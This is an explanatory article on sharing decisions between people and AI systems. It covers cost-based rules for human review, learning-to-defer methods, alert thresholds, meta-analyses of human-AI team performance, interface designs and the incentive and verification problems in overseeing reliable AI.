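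In interviews, 13 of the participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's summary of the findings, recommends such guidance, as well as monitoring the decisions that people and AI make together and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases. A benefits office could follow this advice by comparing refusal rates for similar claims from different groups before and after caseworkers review the software's recommendations. If the gap stayed the same after review, the office would know that its caseworkers were not correcting it.

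## Dividing the work between people and machines

The EU's rules mostly leave organizations to decide which cases a person reviews and what that person sees. A sensible rule is to send a case to a person when doing so is expected to reduce the cost of errors by more than the person's time costs. To apply this rule, an organization has to predict how often people will be right once they have seen the machine's advice.

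### When a case is worth a person's time

Suppose that software in a benefits office estimates a probability *x* that a claim is valid. If its estimates are accurate and it decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a caseworker who sees the estimate decides correctly, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of her time. The claim should go to her if

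*L* × [*V*(*x*) − max(*x*, 1 − *x*)] > *c*

If an error costs $200 and six minutes of a caseworker's time cost $5, her review is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct decision by more than 2.5 percentage points. When the software's confidence is 60% and she would be right 75% of the time, her review lowers the expected cost of errors by $30. When the software's confidence is 99%, even a perfect caseworker could lower it by only $2, so the software should decide alone if the law allows it.

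In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured *V* in an online experiment. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, could follow a link to a Google search, and then gave their own probability.

When the AI was confident, the participants did worse than the AI. A person who reasoned perfectly would never do worse, because she could always copy its answer. Agarwal and colleagues found that the participants gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but trusted their own information too much, whereas the radiologists in the X-ray study gave the AI too little weight. The participants also tried less hard when the AI was confident, but this made their own information only slightly less accurate.

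The researchers used these measurements to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, which they then tested in a second round. They planned for 2,000 participants in that round (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*). All five predictions came within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

| Cases where the AI is confident | Other cases | Result |
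|---|---|---|
| AI decides | People decide with the AI's estimate | Most accurate |
| AI decides | People decide without it | Statistically indistinguishable from the most accurate |
| People decide with the AI's estimate | People decide with the AI's estimate | Best if people must decide every case |
| People decide with a three-level signal | People decide with a three-level signal | Statistically indistinguishable from showing the exact estimate |
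| People decide alone | People decide alone | Significantly worse than with the AI's estimate |

Nearly all the benefit came from assigning each case to either a person or the AI, rather than having both work on it. The AI's output is of little help to people when the AI is unsure, and human review adds nothing when it is confident. In the calculation for chest X-rays, most cases also went to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

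Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, people should still get some of the cases, but far fewer, and that the best arrangement would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. On this task, the cost of people's time could easily outweigh so small a gain. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. The participants were not trained fact-checkers.

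### How software learns to defer

In a method called learning to defer, developers train a program to decide which expert, a person or another AI system, should handle each case. They give it past cases with known answers and the answers each available expert gave. For a new case, the program estimates each expert's chance of error, adds the expert's fee, and picks the expert with the lowest total.

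*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends this method so that the program also chooses what information the expert gets. In an invented example, an error costs $100, a generalist charges $5, a specialist charges $12, and a background report costs $6.

| | Chance of error | Expected cost of errors | Fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
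| Generalist | 20% | $20 | $5 | $25 |
| Generalist with report | 8% | $8 | $11 | $19 |
| Specialist | 10% | $10 | $12 | $22 |
| Specialist with report | 9% | $9 | $18 | $27 |

The report is worth buying for the generalist because it prevents $12 of expected errors, compared with only $1 for the specialist. Without the report, the specialist would be the better choice, so a program that chose between them before considering the report would pick the wrong person.

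Training such a program is harder than filling in the table. One natural approach multiplies a score for the choice of expert by a score for the choice of information. Montreuil and colleagues prove that this can fail. In one of their examples, the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But one common formula also counts the first expert's loss with advice, an option nobody would use. The program therefore compares 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 with 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40 and picks the second expert.

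Their own method estimates each option's chance of error separately for cases a reference expert gets right and cases the expert gets wrong. If an option is wrong on 10% of the cases the expert gets right and 60% of those the expert gets wrong, and the expert is wrong 20% of the time, the option's overall chance of error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. The method makes good use of incomplete records because the reference expert's answer is available for every past case, even when the paid information is not.

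Learning to defer usually treats the experts' behavior as fixed, but people may behave differently when the division of cases changes. A caseworker who knows that software has already granted the easy claims has reason to be more suspicious of the ones she gets. Agarwal and colleagues criticize earlier research on triage for ignoring such changes in people's beliefs and effort. Their method allows for these changes if people respond only to the probability they are given, not to how it is presented.

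People's time is also limited, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models this with an expert queue that can hold only a limited number of cases. A six-minute case may then delay other cases as well as take up six minutes of an expert's paid time. A good routing program would refer cases to experts less often when the queue is long.

### Where to set an alert

Many workplaces use a simpler version of the same rule, in which software raises an alert when a case scores above a certain level and a person reviews every alert. Suppose the software screens 10,000 cases, 100 of which have a problem, and each alert takes six minutes to review.

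| | 95% specificity, 90% sensitivity | 99% specificity, 90% sensitivity | 99% specificity, 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| False alerts | 495 | 99 | 99 |
| Total alerts | 585 | 189 | 179 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 15% | 48% | 45% |
| Missed problems | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Hours of review | 58.5 | 18.9 | 17.9 |

Raising specificity from 95% to 99% cuts review time by two thirds. If sensitivity stays at 90%, reviewers save this time without missing more true cases, but keeping it there usually takes better software or more information about each case. An organization that only raises the score cutoff will probably lose some true alerts along with the false ones.

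If sensitivity falls to 80%, the stricter setting saves 40.6 hours and misses 10 more problems. It is worth choosing only if missing a problem does less harm than losing about four hours of a reviewer's time, which might be true of a duplicate invoice but not of a cancer.

The decision concerns only the 406 alerts that the stricter setting would remove, of which just 10, or about one in 41, are true. The overall share of true alerts at the looser setting, 15%, can mislead here because it also includes the alerts that the stricter setting would keep.

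The table also assumes that reviewers recognize every true alert. If they catch 80% of the true alerts when they have 585 alerts to review, they find 72 problems. If they catch 95% when they have 179, they find 76. Software that detects fewer problems could therefore lead people to find more of them. A manager would need to measure how reviewers perform at both settings to know whether this happens.

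Jourdan (2024), in *From Assistance to Empowerment*, gives a real example of the trade-off. Her software marks other aircraft in video filmed from a plane. The table shows how both kinds of error changed as she raised the confidence the software needed before it marked anything. Each kind of error is set to 100 at the lowest threshold.

| Confidence threshold | False alarms | Missed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
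| 20% | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 65 | 103 |
| 60% | 29 | 108 |
| 80% | Less than 1 | 131 |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms by a much larger percentage than it increases misses, but the percentages in the two columns are based on different numbers of errors. At its default threshold, the software found 77% of aircraft, and 96% of its marks were correct. For every 100 aircraft, it therefore missed 23 and raised only about 3 false alarms. Starting from those figures, a 35% cut in false alarms would remove about one, and a 3% rise in misses would add 0.7. Few pilots would accept that trade, because overlooking an aircraft is far more dangerous than looking for one that isn't there.

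### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers.

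They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results (the standard deviation). A *g* of 0.5 means one group's average is half a standard deviation better than the other's.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 better (95% CI 0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 better (0.45 to 0.61) |
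| The better of people alone and AI alone | 0.23 worse (0.07 to 0.39) | 0.35 worse (0.18 to 0.52) |

AI helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with generative AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

The right comparison depends on the employer's options. If the law requires a person to make the decision, the employer should compare people with and without AI. Comparing the human-AI team with the better of the person or the AI working alone makes sense only if the employer could give the whole task to either one and knows in advance which is better. That comparison is also slightly unfair to the team, because researchers pick the better performer after seeing the results, which tends to overstate how good that performer is.

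In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone, by 0.46, when people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks.

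| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews made the AI's decisions worse, while people who were good at identifying birds corrected many of its mistakes. As AI improves, people will make its decisions worse on more tasks, so showing its advice to a person who makes the final decision will become less attractive.

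The type of task mattered too. In the 2024 analysis, combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose among fixed options. They gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance. An AI draft can save a person routine work even if she has the better ideas, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each did the whole job.

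Dividing a task between people and AI might avoid this duplication. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts to each in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was far from statistically significant. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work. This is a correlation across experiments that also differed in other ways, so it justifies testing such designs but does not prove that they work.

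The 2026 analysis also has weaknesses. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, and removing the outliers among them shrinks the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. Small experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers. When another AI system checked samples of 30 papers, it agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

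Both analyses combine different measures of performance, and the 2026 one counts finishing faster as doing better. Neither gives a separate result for mental effort, so they can't show whether people who performed better with AI also had to work harder.

### Changing what people see

If people use advice badly, an employer could make them decide before they see it, so that they can't simply copy it. Harvard D3 suggests interfaces that prompt people to engage with a case before showing a recommendation. It draws on a study by Dell'Acqua, who found that people can make better decisions with a less precise AI because they pay more attention. But that study varied the quality of the AI and didn't test changes to the order of the steps.

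The X-ray experiment came close to testing this. Some of its radiologists read every scan first without AI and then with it, and the AI's predictions did little to improve their accuracy. For fact-checking, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how accurate a formula could be if it combined people's own probabilities with the AI's. It was only about as accurate as letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and giving people the rest. People might also exaggerate their answers if they knew that a formula would adjust them.

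Deciding first also takes more time, because the person has to do the whole job unaided on every case. It may still be worthwhile where people need to keep their skills, but it is unlikely to reduce workload.

Explanations are a more popular remedy. Jourdan tested them on 74 licensed pilots, who counted the other aircraft in flight-simulator videos. Software drew boxes around the aircraft it detected. For 35 of the pilots, the explanation was the color of each box, which was stronger when the software's confidence was higher. The other 39 saw identical boxes. Each pilot watched one scene in which the software was right, one in which it marked an aircraft that did not exist, and one in which it missed an aircraft.

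| Software's output | Correct counts, plain boxes | Correct counts, with confidence | Mental workload (1–7), plain boxes | Mental workload (1–7), with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87% | 91% | 4.15 | 4.45 |
| Marked a nonexistent aircraft | 8% | 66% | 4.17 | 5.21 |
| Missed an aircraft | 8% | 11% | 4.18 | 4.49 |

The explanation helped the pilots a great deal when the software marked an aircraft that wasn't there, but it also raised their mental workload by about one point out of seven. None of the other differences between the two groups was statistically significant. The extra effort may partly explain the improvement, because a pilot who doubts a box has to search that part of the sky herself. When the software missed an aircraft, there was no box to color, so the explanation gave the pilots no reason to look again.

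With plain boxes, 92% of the pilots repeated the software's error, whichever kind it made. The experiment had no group without software, so it doesn't show how many aircraft these pilots would have counted correctly by themselves. The pilots also had no task besides counting. A pilot who is flying has less attention to spare, so the extra workload could do more harm and the explanation could be less useful.

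Results for explanations in general are mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from showing explanations or the AI's confidence, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. The pilots' results suggest one reason for the disagreement, since the same explanation was very useful for one kind of error and nearly useless for another. Explanations may also have benefits that don't show up in a single test. In another of Jourdan's experiments, radiologists outlined 690 brain tumors with AI support, and explanations helped them learn from the AI without picking up its mistakes.

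Another approach is to limit what people can choose. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they put out a spreading wildfire one square at a time. An AI scored every burning square, and players could choose only among those that scored close to the best. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how close the score had to be. At 1, players could pick any burning square, and near 0 they usually had to pick the one the AI scored best.

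At the best setting, around 0.1, players did about 30% better than people who chose freely, measured by how much of the forest caught fire. They also did 2.3% better than the AI alone, which was itself far better than unaided people. Players didn't have to judge when to trust the AI, because it had already removed the options it rated as bad, but they could still use their own judgment to choose among the rest.

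The gain over the AI is small and comes from a simple game. Straitouri and colleagues recorded the players' moves and scores, which don't show whether choosing from a shorter list took less effort, though it plausibly did. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* presents a mathematical model of online shopping that assumes, without measuring it, that the effort of choosing grows with the logarithm of the number of options. Under that assumption, cutting a list from 16 to 8 saves as much effort as cutting it from 4 to 2.

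Narrowing the options also prevents people from correcting some of the AI's worst mistakes. If the AI leaves the best treatment off the list, a doctor limited to the list cannot prescribe it. EU law would require a way to override the list in high-risk uses, but people who can override it may lose some of the benefit of narrowing the options.

### Paying people to watch a machine that rarely fails

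Even a good interface works only if people stay attentive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that as AI becomes more reliable, an employer has to pay more to keep people checking it. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes their argument.

Suppose that an uncaught AI error costs an employer $2,000, and that a worker can catch every error by checking the AI's output, which takes effort worth $1 to her. The employer cannot see whether she checks and cannot fine her, but it can pay a bonus when the final result is correct. If the AI is wrong with probability *e*, checking raises her chance of the bonus by *e*, so the bonus must be at least $1/*e* to make checking worth her effort.

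| AI's error rate | Value of checking, per case | Bonus needed, per case | Employer's cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 | $10 | Pay for checking: $10 |
| 1% | $20 | $100 | Accept the errors: $20 |
| 0.1% | $2 | $1,000 | Accept the errors: $2 |

Checking is always worth more than the $1 of effort it takes. But once the AI's error rate falls to 1%, the worker would earn the bonus 99% of the time without checking, so the employer would have to pay $100 to get her to check. The employer accepts $20 of expected errors instead. It would be better off with an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, because it could afford to have someone check that AI's work. At an error rate of 0.1%, the AI is so reliable that the lack of checking hardly matters.

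The worker in this example knows exactly how reliable the AI is, unlike the overconfident worker in Qi and Wang's model. Correcting her beliefs would not help, because she is right that checking is seldom worth the effort.

Bastani and Cachon recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose that the AI with a 1% error rate makes all its mistakes in a recognizable tenth of cases. Its error rate in those cases is 10%, so a $10 bonus is enough, and the employer pays it only for those cases. The average cost falls from $100 to $1 per case.

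The employer could also pay for each error caught instead of each correct result. At a 1% error rate, a reward of $100 per error would average $1 per case, and a worker who doesn't check would earn nothing. But confirming that each reported error was real may be expensive. Planted errors would be easy to confirm, since the employer already knows where they are. If it planted them in 5% of cases and paid $20 for each one caught, the reward would again average $1 per case. The worker would also find the real errors, as long as the planted ones looked the same.

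The Wharton article claims that the paradox helps explain why many AI projects stall after early success. That is plausible, but the article argues from incentives and doesn't measure how often projects stall for this reason. Many doctors and engineers check their work without a bonus for each case, because they care about the result or fear the consequences of a mistake. Such motives reduce the bonus needed to keep people attentive, though probably not to zero when almost every check finds nothing.

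### Finding out whether the machine is better

A supervisor who pays full attention may still not learn whether to trust the machine. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan (2023) used a mathematical model to study a person who oversees a machine's recommendations and only finds out whether they were right when she acts, a problem they call verification bias. For example, a doctor who decides against a biopsy may never learn whether the patient has cancer.

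Suppose that a doctor and a machine disagree about 80 patients, and she follows her own judgment each time.

| | Patients | Patients with cancer | What the doctor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| She orders a biopsy, and the machine advised against it | 40 | 8 | The machine would have missed 8 cancers |
| She decides against a biopsy, and the machine advised one | 40 | 12 | Nothing |

The machine would have found four more cancers with the same number of biopsies. But the doctor sees only the eight cancers it would have missed, so she cannot tell that it is better than she is. Her one-sided evidence might lead an outsider to think, wrongly, that she distrusts machines.

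*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* identifies conditions under which such a supervisor never makes up her mind about whether the machine is better than she is, so she regularly overrules it but never ignores it completely. She may also come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023) quotes Gurkan's advice that people should learn from machines "constantly, not just selectively".

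The problem is probably less severe in medicine than in the model, because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually. The doctor may learn of the mistake years later if the patient returns to her. In other jobs, people may never learn whether they decided correctly. For example, an employer who rejects an applicant the software recommended seldom finds out how well that person would have done.

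*To Defer or Not to Defer?* models a routing program that either accepts an AI's answer or sends the case to an expert. The program gets feedback on whether the AI was right only when an expert reviews the case, so the answers it accepts give it no information about the AI's accuracy. To measure that accuracy, an organization therefore has to have experts check some cases that the program would otherwise accept without review.

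Such an audit can take more work than the reviews themselves. In the alert example with 99% specificity and 90% sensitivity, the software clears 9,811 cases and misses 10 problems among them. Reviewing a random 500 of the cleared cases would take 50 hours, compared with 18.9 hours for all the alerts. The sample would also have about a 60% chance of containing none of the missed problems. Finding none would still be consistent with up to about 59 missed problems, which would mean a sensitivity of only 60%. Auditors could find more missed problems with the same effort by taking most of their sample from just below the alert cutoff, where missed problems should be most common, and a smaller random sample from the rest.
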